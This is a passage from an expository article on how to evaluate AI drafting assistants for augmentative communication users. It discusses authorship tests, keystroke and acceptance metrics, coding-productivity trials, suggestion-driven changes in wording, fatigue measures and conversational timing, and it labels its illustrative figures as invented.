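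Users know what they meant, so their judgement is indispensable, but giving it takes effort, and reading a fluent draft can change what they remember wanting to say. They may also be judging something other than accuracy, such as whether the text feels like their own or how easy it was to write. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people recruited online to write an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggesting one sentence at a time. With AI, participants' sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the work felt about 0.9 points easier.

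Part of that drop may come from the tasks, since everyone wrote the email without help and people may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal. The comparison between groups is sounder because both groups did the same tasks. Half of the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing, and their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of the others. Suggestions in a user's own style can therefore make a text feel more like theirs, even if they don't make it more accurate. "Does this say what you meant?" and "Does this sound like you?" need separate ratings. At five seconds a selection, two ratings for each of 40 messages would take a user nearly seven minutes.

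Task success measures whether the message had the intended result, such as the keys reaching Marina at the reception desk. It needs no target text and measures what the user often cares about most. But the other person can make up for a bad message by guessing or asking, and task success doesn't assess the rest of the draft. The keys may reach Marina after an email that also offered a phone call the user can't make. Much conversation also has no task. Waller and her colleagues note that its goal is often just to keep talking, and that the people involved revise it together as they go.

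Reviewing logs lets users judge messages from real life, without a conversation partner waiting. Frisch and colleagues suggest that users rate how accurate each AI-assisted message was and how much control they kept. Logs leave out what users gave up trying to say, and users may talk less naturally when they know they are being logged, as the autoethnography's lead author found. His app also recorded only his side of each conversation, and a reply such as "yes, the second one" is hard to judge without the question. It helps to review messages soon afterwards and to review only a sample. He would have had to read 6,564 messages to review them all, but only 153 to review those in which he had accepted a suggestion.

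### Testing who supplied the content

AAC researchers have previously faced the question of who wrote a message. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, arm or shoulder of a person with a communication impairment while the person points to letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* traces the method to Rosemary Crossley's work with teenagers with cerebral palsy in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. The method seemed to reveal unexpected abilities. According to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which is sympathetic to the method, the original aim was to withdraw the support as people became more proficient.

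The question of authorship became urgent when messages produced this way reached the courts, including allegations of sexual abuse in the United States. If the facilitator was guiding the disabled person's hand, perhaps without realising it, the allegation did not come from them but from the facilitator.

Researchers tested this, typically by showing the person a picture that the facilitator couldn't see and asking the person to type what it showed. In a stricter version, the facilitator saw a different picture. If the person saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, a typed "cup" must have come from the facilitator. Griffiths and colleagues report that in blinded tests the messages were overwhelmingly the facilitator's. Several professional bodies, including the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, advise against the method or prohibit it.

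Some researchers still argue that users contribute to the writing. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both the user's and the facilitator's styles in facilitated texts, but concedes that this cannot show where the content came from. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* bases its case for users' agency on where they look as they spell with an assistant's help. Such evidence would settle even less about a drafting system, because a personalised model can copy the user's style while inventing the content, and a log of the user selecting "accept" does not show who thought of the offer to call.

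Griffiths and colleagues compare facilitated communication with some uses of language models in communication aids. They had ChatGPT reply to a conversation partner with no input from a user, and it chatted plausibly about the rain and a pub crawl. When they supplied a few interests, such as Marvel comics and Manchester City, it made small talk about those. If a carer had chosen the interests, the user's apparent opinions would be the carer's guesses.

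They do not claim that every aid with a language model works like this. Literate users differ from people in facilitated communication because they can read the draft and accept or reject it with a selection of their own. For literate users, the useful question is how much of the content they contributed and how much they only accepted.

### A private-facts test for drafting systems

The authorship test can be adapted to answer that question. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

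1. The evaluator prepares cards with five facts each. One card might say that the user will be at the dentist on Thursday, that their sister Ines will collect a parcel for them, that she will come at 4:20, that she has their passport, and that the doorbell is broken. Pictures or a recording work better than full sentences, which people might simply copy.
2. The drafting system receives none of these facts, either in its stored text or in the conversation.
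3. The user writes a message passing on the facts. They use the assistant for half of the cards and their usual keyboard for the other half, in random order.
4. The software saves the cue, the first draft, the final text and every selection.
5. Two people who do not know which method produced each text mark every fact as carried, altered or missing, and list any other claims.
6. The user looks at the extra claims and says which ones they had left to the system. The rest count as invented.

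The results below are made up, for one user who wrote six messages with each method. Each method therefore had 30 facts to carry.

| | Carried | Altered | Missing | Invented claims | Selections per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual keyboard | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| Assistant, first draft | 19 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Assistant, text sent | 25 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 41 |

With the assistant, the user made 15% fewer selections but conveyed two fewer facts. That is 9.8 selections per fact, compared with 10.7 with the keyboard, a difference of 8%. The user corrected three of the four altered facts but left six of the nine invented claims, perhaps because deleting them seemed less worthwhile. Altered and missing facts need separate counts because they have different consequences. If the message leaves out the time, the recipient can ask, but if it wrongly gives the time as 3:20, Ines may find nobody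 at home.

The facts on the card must be hard to guess. If the card gives the weekday of an appointment, a system that picks a weekday at random will be right one time in five, and the evaluator would credit the user with a fact the system guessed. Running the system several times without the cue shows how many facts it gets right by luck.

Evaluators can also adapt the stricter test from facilitated communication, in which the helper and the user see different things. They can put an old fact in the system's stored text, such as that Marina works at reception, and give the user a card saying that Tom has taken over. If the user enters *keys with tom* and the draft still names Marina, the stored text has overridden what the user entered. This could easily happen in daily life, because stored text goes out of date.

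The evaluator should explain carefully to users that the test evaluates the software, and that the keyboard condition measures how many facts each person conveys without it. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* reports that AAC users worry about undue judgement over who wrote their messages, and speaking people who use AI to write emails rarely have to prove that the ideas were theirs. Users may also leave out a fact on purpose, so the evaluator should ask about missing facts before counting them against either method.

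Assigned facts are not the user's own concerns, and a system that conveys them accurately may still sound nothing like the user. The test suits messages in which the details matter most, such as arrangements, instructions and medical reports. A joke or a condolence message may contain no facts to count, so the evaluator has to rely on the user's judgement, collected when changing the text takes them no effort.

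## What AI writing assistants are scored on now

The private-facts test requires an evaluator who knows what the user needed to say. An email program or code editor has no record of that, so developers mostly score mainstream assistants on what the software can log.

Suppose a writer composes an email in a program that suggests the next few words in grey. The program makes 40 suggestions. She accepts 10 of them, each 30 characters long, and later deletes 60 of those 300 characters. She types the other 260 characters herself, so the finished email has 500. She also presses 10 keys to accept suggestions and 10 to make the deletions, for a total of 280 keystrokes.

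| Measure | Calculation | This email |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted / suggestions shown | 10/40 = 25% |
| AI share, counted on acceptance | accepted characters / (accepted + typed characters) | 300/560 = 54% |
| AI share of the finished text | AI characters left at the end / length of the text | 240/500 = 48% |
| Retention | accepted characters still there after a set time / accepted characters | 240/300 = 80% |
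| Edit distance | fewest edits that turn the system's text into what the writer kept / length of the system's text | 60/300 = 20% |
| Keystroke savings | 1 − keys pressed / length of the text | 1 − 280/500 = 44% |

Developers also measure time to finish, from starting a piece of work to sending or submitting it. This figure is of little use unless compared with the time similar work takes without the assistant.

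### Keystroke savings under another name

The AI share of the finished text is keystroke savings with some of the keys left out. If the writer keeps everything she types:

keystroke savings = AI share − (keys spent accepting, prompting and correcting) / length of the finished text

In the example, that is 48% − 20/500 = 44%. The formula also fits the 480-character email about Sam and the keys. The user typed 24 of its characters, so the assistant's share was 95%. The cue took 24 keystrokes, and selecting the words to replace took 6 more. Subtracting 30/480 from 95% gives the 89% saving measured against the draft. The AI share therefore has the same baseline problem, and an assistant can raise its share by writing more.

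A published share also depends on what the developer counts. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the author of about 4% of commits on the code-hosting site GitHub. A commit is a saved batch of changes that can contain one line or a thousand, so a share of commits can't be compared with a share of characters. It may also miss code that an assistant wrote and a person committed under their own name.

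Acceptance rate doesn't measure keystroke savings, so a developer can raise it without saving the writer any keystrokes. If the program stopped showing 20 of the suggestions that the writer ignored, her rate would double to 50%, but she would still press 280 keys. Having fewer suggestions to read might save her time, but the rate doesn't measure that either.

Retention should be measured over a period that suits the kind of text. People don't edit emails after sending them, so measuring retention a day later gives the same result as measuring it when the email is sent. Code can stay in place for months because it works or because nobody has looked at it.

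Edit distance is the measure closest to the repair counts in the earlier sections, but it counts the fewest changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, not the effort of making them. Replacing "somewhere safe" with "with Marina at reception" is an edit of four words in a 96-word email, or 4%, but it took the user 30 keystrokes, more than typing the cue did. The apology and the offer to call add nothing to the distance, because the user left them in.

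### More code, few more releases

Programmers leave a record of every stage of their work, so software can show how far a count of output can differ from the amount of finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

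| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

By these estimates, each release has about 13 times as many lines of code behind it as before. Some of those lines may have improved the software, but Demirer and colleagues could judge that only indirectly. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in the use of new apps during their first three months. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so part of the increase may come from a busy period they were about to start anyway. The researchers checked for this, for example by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

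In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to compare earlier and later adopters of coding tools. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, far less than in the GitHub data, partly because the average includes employees who didn't use the tools. The number of completed work items did not rise reliably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more code back for changes.

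Writing code is also only 25 to 35% of software development, according to the commentator Dubach (2026). If the share is 30% and an assistant doubles coding speed, the whole job still takes 85% as long (70% for the other work plus 15% for coding).

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed the work itself. They ran METR's randomised trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their own large software projects for five years on average:

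1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug.
2. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, had it reviewed, and reported their time. Most also recorded their screens.

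The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

In the recordings, developers working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Yet on tasks with AI, they produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. A toolmaker that logged only lines of code would have reported a large gain.

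Some participants found that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept a slower tool. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

### Later trials with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for both results extends to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the results weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without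 it.

A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave out even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the ten, the trial shows no difference. Across all eleven, AI cuts the work from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%.

In a November pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold the tasks best suited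 to AI. The design compares two assistants, so testing whether either is better than none would require another trial.

Asking people how much faster AI makes them is easier than measuring it, but unreliable. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast but their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the survey phrased the question. METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because participants in its earlier research overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points.

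Speed differs from value in much the same way that savings measured against the draft differ from savings measured against the user's own message. Someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. They made that chart ten times as fast, but if they would never have spent more than two hours on it, the other eight shouldn't count as time saved.

Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) said they used coding agents largely for work outside their usual tasks, including work they would otherwise have put off. Of the 67 who said what had made them lose time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking it. The survey's question about hours saved did not cover time spent on AI-written material from colleagues. Longer emails also take their recipients longer to read.

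For ordinary office work, the best timings come from Microsoft's field experiments with its Copilot assistant in 2023 and 2024. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers for six months. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 31%. The average reduction among everyone who received it was 1.3 hours a week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers, reports that access to Copilot cut the time they spent reading email by 7%, or 12 minutes a week, a saving that a keystroke count would not measure. Workers with access opened fewer emails, read each one faster, and replied to as many conversations as before.

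Saving keystrokes is still one of programmers' main reasons for using AI assistants, along with finishing tasks sooner and not having to remember syntax, according to a survey of 410 programmers cited in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

### When suggestions change the text

All these measures treat the finished text as fixed, but suggestions also affect what people write. For *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 109 people to caption twelve photographs on their own phones or tablets. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always on the screen, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions only when the model was confident.

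The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those that people wrote without seeing suggestions, so they could compare the wording of the captions.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions always on |
|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Predictable words | 7.9 | 8.3 |
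| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Predictable share of the caption | 55% | 61% |

With suggestions, people left out or replaced about one unpredictable word per caption. Some chose plainer words, such as "man" instead of "hitter". Others may have skipped a word because the list already offered the next one. In one of the researchers' examples, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" in the list and picks it. Captions written with suggestions also seemed to have fewer adjectives, especially colours, but Arnold and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

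This kind of omission can raise a savings score. Entering "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" by word prediction took 17 selections for 38 characters, a saving of 55%. If the list offers "jacket" straight after "my" and the user picks it, "Can you bring my jacket tomorrow?" takes 12 selections for 33 characters. The saving rises to 64%, but if the user has two jackets, the other person may bring the wrong one.

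The captions allow a rough estimate of the effect on an average score. Assume that every word has five characters including the space, a predictable word takes one selection, and any other word takes three. A perfect user would need 28.0 selections to enter the average caption written without suggestions, a saving of 61.7%, and 25.0 to enter the average caption written with them, a saving of 64.0%. The software is the same in both calculations, so the extra 2.3 points come entirely from the change in what people wrote. Trnka's topic technique added only 1.0 to 1.4 points. An evaluator who let each participant write freely with two systems could easily mistake a shift towards the predicted words for a better language model.

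Evaluators can run the same simulated perfect user on both sets of messages, as with other composed texts, to see how much of the difference comes from the writing. They can then count the details in each set, such as names, colours and times, to see what people left out.

Arnold and colleagues also found that captions written with suggestions were much less likely to contain typing errors, and that people found the work easier. Most people typed faster with suggestions, although the gain was smaller for faster typists, as in the phone studies. The researchers tried showing suggestions only when the model was confident, with the threshold set to hide about half of them. This would normally raise the acceptance rate, but it made no detectable difference to speed.

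Arnold and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which suggested phrases influenced what people wrote more than single-word suggestions did, and could change how positive or negative their reviews were. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a language model's behaviour steered users' judgements and viewpoints, and other work in which writing with such models made content less varied.

An assistant can also raise its savings score by steering what people write. Suppose someone reviewing a restaurant has typed "The food was" and wants to add "fine", but the list offers "amazing". Typing two letters and then picking "fine" takes three selections for five characters, including the space, a saving of 40%. Picking "amazing" takes one selection for eight characters, a saving of 88%. One test is to record writers' opinions before they start, then randomly assign them to assistants that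 lean in opposite directions. If the finished reviews differ in the same directions, the assistants are supplying some of the opinion. Savings and acceptance rates may not reveal this, because they could be identical for both assistants.

However, a larger share of AI text doesn't necessarily make people feel less ownership of what they write. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people whose suggestions matched a sample of their own writing used about five percentage points more AI text than others and also felt more ownership of the text. The share can be the same whether a system supplies words the writer would have chosen or replaces them with different ones.

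### What applies to people who type slowly

In the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, a writer rejects a suggested sentence by continuing to type. An office worker who types fast can do this with little effort, so their acceptance rate is some evidence of the suggestions' quality. It is weaker evidence for a gaze typist, who may accept a flawed sentence to avoid typing a better one.

The 19% slowdown in Becker and colleagues' trial doesn't transfer either, because those developers had little typing time to save. Suppose a two-hour task needs 1,500 characters of typing by hand, or 300 with AI. At the 76.5 words a minute that Roy and colleagues measured on desktop computers, AI saves about three minutes of typing. If the task still takes 19% longer, or 23 minutes, the extra prompting, waiting and checking must take about 26 minutes. A developer who types by gaze at 8.1 words a minute would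 save nearly 30 minutes of typing, so with the same 26 minutes of extra work they would finish about four minutes sooner. Correcting the code by gaze could easily use up those four minutes.

The trials' methods are more useful to an AAC evaluator than their results. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before randomizing them, so a longer answer could not count as more work. An evaluator can ask a user which messages they need to send that week, then randomly choose which ones to write with the assistant. The user should list all of them, including the long ones they dread typing, or the trial will leave out the messages on which the assistant helps most. If someone won't go back to their old keyboard even for short sessions, the evaluator can compare two assistants on the same messages, as METR did with its two models, which will at least show which one serves the user better.

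Drift towards predictable text probably affects slow typists more, although Arnold and colleagues did not test them. Adding "blue" to the jacket message takes three selections, which is less than a second for a phone typist and about 12 seconds for someone who needs four seconds a key. People weigh that effort against how much the word matters to the listener. Effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because Arnold and colleagues' participants wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. The suggested words also influenced them. A user who writes shorter messages after receiving a new prediction system may be saving effort on words they don't need, or may have stopped mentioning things that are hard to enter. Asking them to reread a few of the shorter messages and add anything they left out would help to tell which.

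## Judging effort and the conversation itself

A prediction list can be useful even if it makes nobody faster, because making selections can be tiring and uncomfortable as well as slow. Copestake's user with ALS found each movement tiring and somewhat painful. Frisch and colleagues note that people who type by gaze or switch may get eye strain or other physical symptoms from the equipment.

If tiredness ends a person's typing for the day, the amount they can write depends on how many selections each message takes. The jacket sentence takes 39 selections letter by letter, including the speak key, so someone who can manage 600 selections a day can enter it about 15 times. With a list that saves 30% of selections, they can enter it about 22 times. If the list also makes each selection take 1.43 times as long, their typing speed stays the same, but they still write 43% more. If a selection takes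 four seconds without the list, their 600 selections take 40 minutes without it and 57 minutes with it.

This calculation assumes that only selections are tiring, which is plausible for someone who moves a head stick to every key. But a gaze typist uses their eyes both to select keys and to read the list. At the speeds of SpeakFaster's first gaze typist, copying the jacket sentence by word prediction takes 18 selections and 72 seconds. Entering initials and then spelling out three letters takes 13 selections and 74 seconds, so he makes 28% fewer selections but uses his eyes for about as long. Frisch and colleagues say that eye trackers and brain-computer interfaces demand constant attention and allow few breaks. For people who use these devices, minutes of use may be a better measure of effort than selections.

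### Measuring effort and fatigue

Selections also differ in how much effort they take. The CARE Efficiency Score, which Frisch and colleagues suggest, estimates the effort of pressing a button from how far the user must move and how much they must visually scan. Two layouts with identical keystroke savings can therefore get different scores if one puts the suggestions at the far edge of the screen.

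Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s, people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. The ratings below are an invented example for one person who tried two ways of typing.

| Scale | Letter by letter | With sentence suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 65 |
| Physical demand | 80 | 45 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 50 |
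| Poor performance | 25 | 30 |
| Effort | 70 | 60 |
| Frustration | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The averages are equal even though the suggestions replaced physical work with mental work. In the full questionnaire, the person also picks which scale matters more in each of the 15 possible pairs, and each scale is weighted by how often they picked it. If this person ranks physical demand first, then effort, frustration, time pressure, mental demand and performance, the weighted scores are 63 letter by letter and 52 with suggestions. If the order is mental demand, frustration, effort, time pressure, performance and physical demand, the scores are 44 and 56. An evaluator should publish all six ratings. The weights can be collected once instead of after every session, since 15 extra answers take a slow typist more than a minute.

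*P300 brain computer interface* describes a study in which four severely disabled people rated the workload of a brain-controlled system for spelling, email and web browsing. All four named mental demand or time pressure as the main source of their workload, and generally did not count physical demand as part of it. Counting their physical actions would therefore have missed most of what they found hard. Researchers often leave out this kind of workload, according to *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review of implant studies.

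Some of the mental effort comes from reading suggestions. People who tried the word-prediction layouts in *Bridging the Communication Rate Gap* (2023) preferred alphabetical order to having the most probable words first, perhaps because it let them see sooner that a word was missing. A gaze keyboard already has an eye tracker, so its software can count how often the user reads the list without picking anything, but that count doesn't measure how hard the reading was. Noticing that one of five similar sentences has "black" instead of "blue" probably takes more concentration than finding a word in a list of five.

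A questionnaire after a half-hour session shows little about fatigue over a day. An evaluator can ask for a single tiredness rating at the same hours every day and record how many selections the person has made since the previous rating. Comparing days with and without the assistant then shows whether the person tires later or writes more before getting equally tired, and either could be a benefit.

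Time of day also affects how to read the logs. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept more long predictions. If someone accepts 20% of drafts in the morning and 50% in the evening, the evening drafts may be no better. Asking the user the next morning about a few drafts from each period would help show whether they were.

### Talking with stored sentences

In a conversation, timing matters as well as typing effort, because another person is waiting for the reply. Todman and Alm, in *Pragmatics and AAC approaches to conversational goals*, distinguish conversations meant to get something done from those people have mainly for company. Exact meaning is crucial when someone is planning a trip or ordering a meal. In a chat, they argue, a roughly suitable reply that comes quickly can be better than an ideal one after a long silence.

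Their system, TALK, stored whole sentences the user had prepared. It grouped them by person (me or you), time (past, present or future) and question (where, what, how, when, who or why), and the user could change any one of these settings with a single press. A user who had been describing how something happened to them could press "You" and get sentences asking how it had gone for the other person. Other buttons made TALK immediately speak a short reaction, such as agreement or thanks, with randomly varied wording to avoid repetition.

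Using TALK, which relied on sentences written in advance, one physically disabled user reached about 67 words a minute. This is close to the 64 that Kristensson and colleagues give for research systems, and the usual range at the time was 2 to 10. Typing a new sentence during the conversation was as slow as before. In another study, a non-speaking woman trained to use stored text talked almost ten times as fast as with her usual device, including the time she spent searching. She and her conversation partners enjoyed the faster conversations more. Speed may not be the only reason, because a conversation that happened to suit her stored sentences would have been both faster and more pleasant.

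Keystroke savings would not have measured most of this benefit. If a user types the 38-character jacket sentence one evening and retrieves it the next day with three selections, they have made 41 selections, a saving of −8%. But at four seconds a selection, the other person waits 12 seconds instead of two and a half minutes, because the user typed the sentence when nobody was waiting. Retrieving it a second time brings the total to 44 selections for 76 characters, a saving of 42%.

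### Pauses

Thompson (2009), in *Critical Review*, describes an experiment by Todman and Rzepecka that isolated the effect of pauses:

1. Three adults with cerebral palsy held getting-to-know-you conversations through their speech devices.
2. The researchers took five-minute extracts and cut out the pauses before each of the device user's turns, which had lasted about 16 seconds.
3. They made new versions with pauses of 2, 6 or 10 seconds.
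4. Twenty-eight psychology students rated nine conversations, hearing each in only one version, on 14 statements about how the device user came across.

The students judged the device users to be more competent when the pauses were shorter, and the effect was large. The words were identical in every version, so this is good evidence that pause length alone changes how people judge a speaker. Thompson points out that students who heard several pause lengths may have noticed the pauses more than they would in ordinary life. The students were also listening to recordings rather than taking part in the conversations.

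The experiment covered pauses of up to about 16 seconds. At the gaze typist's speeds, the jacket sentence takes 72 seconds by word prediction and 49 by initials when he composes it himself, so the experiment can't show whether a partner's opinion would change between those two. The number of turns would change, however. If the partner speaks for ten seconds at a time and the device for three, a ten-minute conversation has room for about 7 of the user's turns at 72 seconds, nearly 10 at 49, and 24 at the 12 seconds that retrieval takes. An evaluator should therefore record the pause before each turn as well as words a minute.

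Short turns need their own test because they often have to come before the conversation moves on. Someone who has misheard and wants to ask "Who?" must select four characters and the speak key, which takes 20 seconds at four seconds a selection. *Simulation of other-initiated repair using AAC* (2024) collected 58 such questions from transcripts and calculated how long each would take to produce in two popular speech apps, with and without word prediction. An evaluator can do the same calculation using the user's own time per selection.

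### Quick and flawed, or slow and exact

When a stored sentence doesn't suit the conversation, the user must choose between speaking it anyway and taking time to fix it. *Implications of Pragmatic and Cognitive Theories on the Design of Utterance-Based AAC* (McCoy, Bedrosian and Hoag, 2010) summarises experiments on this choice. People who serve the public watched scripted videos of a customer using a speech device in a bookstore, a cinema, a convenience store or a hair salon. The customer either replied within 4 seconds with a flawed message or took 90 seconds to produce an exact one. The example replies below are invented and answer a question about which book the customer wants.

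| Reply | Example | How the viewers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, repetitive | "The bird guide. I want the guide to British birds, the bird guide." | Best in every experiment |
| Quick, too much information | "The guide to British birds, the paperback with colour plates that came out in spring." | In the middle |
| Quick, too little information | "A bird book." | In the middle |
| Slow, exact | "The guide to British birds." | In the middle |
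| Quick, partly irrelevant | "The guide to British birds. My bus was late." | Worst in every experiment |

The order of the three middle replies varied between experiments. The viewers' responses covered both their attitude to the customer and whether the customer got what they came for. When 96 bookstore clerks compared only the quick replies, they also ranked the repetitive one first and the partly irrelevant one last, and they ranked the reply with too much information above the one with too little.

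Waiting 90 seconds for an exact message was therefore better than a quick reply with an irrelevant part, but worse than a quick reply that repeated itself. This is compatible with Todman and Alm's preference for speed, because their argument concerned chat, while these customers wanted something from a stranger with little or no experience of speech devices. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a device should make it hard to pick a sentence that doesn't fit the situation. They organised their prototype by the stages of an event, so that a user in a restaurant sees sentences about drinks when it is time to order them.

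For drafting systems, the results suggest that an unnecessary detail harms a listener's opinion of the user less than an irrelevant remark does. The experiments did not test replies that were relevant and fluent but false, which is the error a language model is most likely to add. A clerk could not have noticed such an error. If the customer wanted the guide to British trees and the device asked for the one on birds, the clerk would hand over the wrong book and might rate the exchange highly.

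### What people say about speed and accuracy

Fried-Oken, Klien and Kinsella (2023), in *Individuals with neurodegenerative disease discuss values about the speed-accuracy trade-off*, asked 66 people about six imagined situations involving communication through a brain-computer interface. Participants did not always put speed first, and their answers depended on the message, the partner, the surroundings and how far the disease had progressed. They were probably the same people whom Klein and colleagues asked about personalized language models, since the totals match.

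Other evidence suggests that speed matters more. *Communication Matters*, a review of devices in palliative care, reports that people with ALS consider 15 to 19 words a minute satisfying. SpeakFaster's first gaze typist would have to write 3.7 times as fast as on his usual keyboard to reach 15. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, said they would consider a brain-computer interface if it was as fast as their current aid. The palliative care review also finds that people who are locked in care less about speed than about being able to communicate reliably at all, and that most were satisfied with brain-controlled spelling even though it was slow.

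How people use a working device is better evidence than such preferences. In Cave's caption study, the text appeared almost as fast as ordinary speech but contained so many errors that participants sometimes went back to slower, more accurate aids. An evaluator can look for similar behavior in logs by finding messages that users typed without the assistant when it was available, and asking why.

### When partners think software chose the words

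An assistant's help can also change how other people regard the user. Frisch and colleagues suggest that conversation partners may think better of someone whose messages sound the way they expect, or may wrongly believe that the AI controls what the person says. They present both as risks and opportunities to investigate, and report no measurements of either.

Older studies of message length provide some evidence on the first possibility. In the experiments that Thompson reviews, people watched an actor use a speech device to produce either single words or phrases of two to four words. In one experiment, 48 people with little or no experience of AAC thought the actor more competent when he used phrases. In an earlier experiment, speech-language pathologists also thought him more competent with phrases, but 24 inexperienced viewers did not. A later experiment with 12 adults with cerebral palsy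 also found no difference. Turning keywords into phrases may therefore impress some strangers, though the effect is inconsistent. None of the viewers had reason to suspect that a machine had written the longer messages.

The method of the pause experiment could directly test the second possibility. Raters would watch the same conversation, with the same words and pauses, after hearing one of three accounts: that the user typed every word, that the user chose from suggestions, or that software wrote the messages and the user approved them. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the account alone. Each rater should hear only one account, because comparing them would draw attention to the difference. Researchers could also ask raters whether they would check an important request with a carer, since a partner who stops taking the user's word does more harm than one who rates the user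 as less friendly.

### Measuring participation

Assistive technology is supposed to help people take part in conversations and decisions, but trials seldom measure this directly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, found that 74.1% of the studies it covered measured accuracy and 16.1% measured speed. The US Food and Drug Administration regards such measures as laboratory tests, not assessments of daily functioning. *Effects of aided communication on communicative participation* reports that many people with ALS particularly value closeness with loved ones, and that talking about physical needs and care becomes crucial as the disease advances.

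The Communicative Participation Item Bank is a questionnaire on which adults with communication disorders rate how much their condition interferes with situations such as talking to strangers, getting a turn in a fast-moving conversation, giving detailed information or persuading a friend. The short form has ten questions, each scored from 0 (interferes very much) to 3 (not at all), for a total between 0 and 30.

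The total score can stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions. For example, an assistant that writes quick but vague replies might raise the scores for getting a turn and saying something quickly by a point each, and lower those for giving detailed information and persuading by a point each. A single answer on a four-point scale is a crude measure, so the evaluator should ask the user for an example of each situation whose score changed.

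A before-and-after comparison would also mislead when the disease is progressive. Suppose a person with ALS scores 14 before receiving the assistant and 11 six months later. If they then score 8 after two weeks without its AI features and 11 again once the features are back, the features are probably helping, and the drop from 14 probably reflects the disease getting worse. The person has to agree to those two weeks, and it may be wrong to ask this of someone whose main way of talking to their family is now the assistant.

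Participation scores do not show whether a person's words were their own. Someone might report less interference in group conversations because the assistant writes amusing remarks that they merely approve, so even when the score rises, an evaluator should ask which remarks the person would want to have made.

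## A complete evaluation, worked through

In this example, a man with ALS types by gaze and needs four seconds for each selection. His keyboard has a word list, and he is thinking of adding either a tool that expands initials into sentences, as SpeakFaster does, or one that writes a draft from keywords. His results below are invented so that every step has numbers. Published reporting guidance covers typing studies and single-case trials but not software that adds its own content, so parts of the procedure are a proposal.

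### The procedure

1. The evaluator asks him what he expects to write in the coming weeks, and they sort the messages by how exact each has to be. He has three kinds: routine requests, personal news and reports to his doctor.
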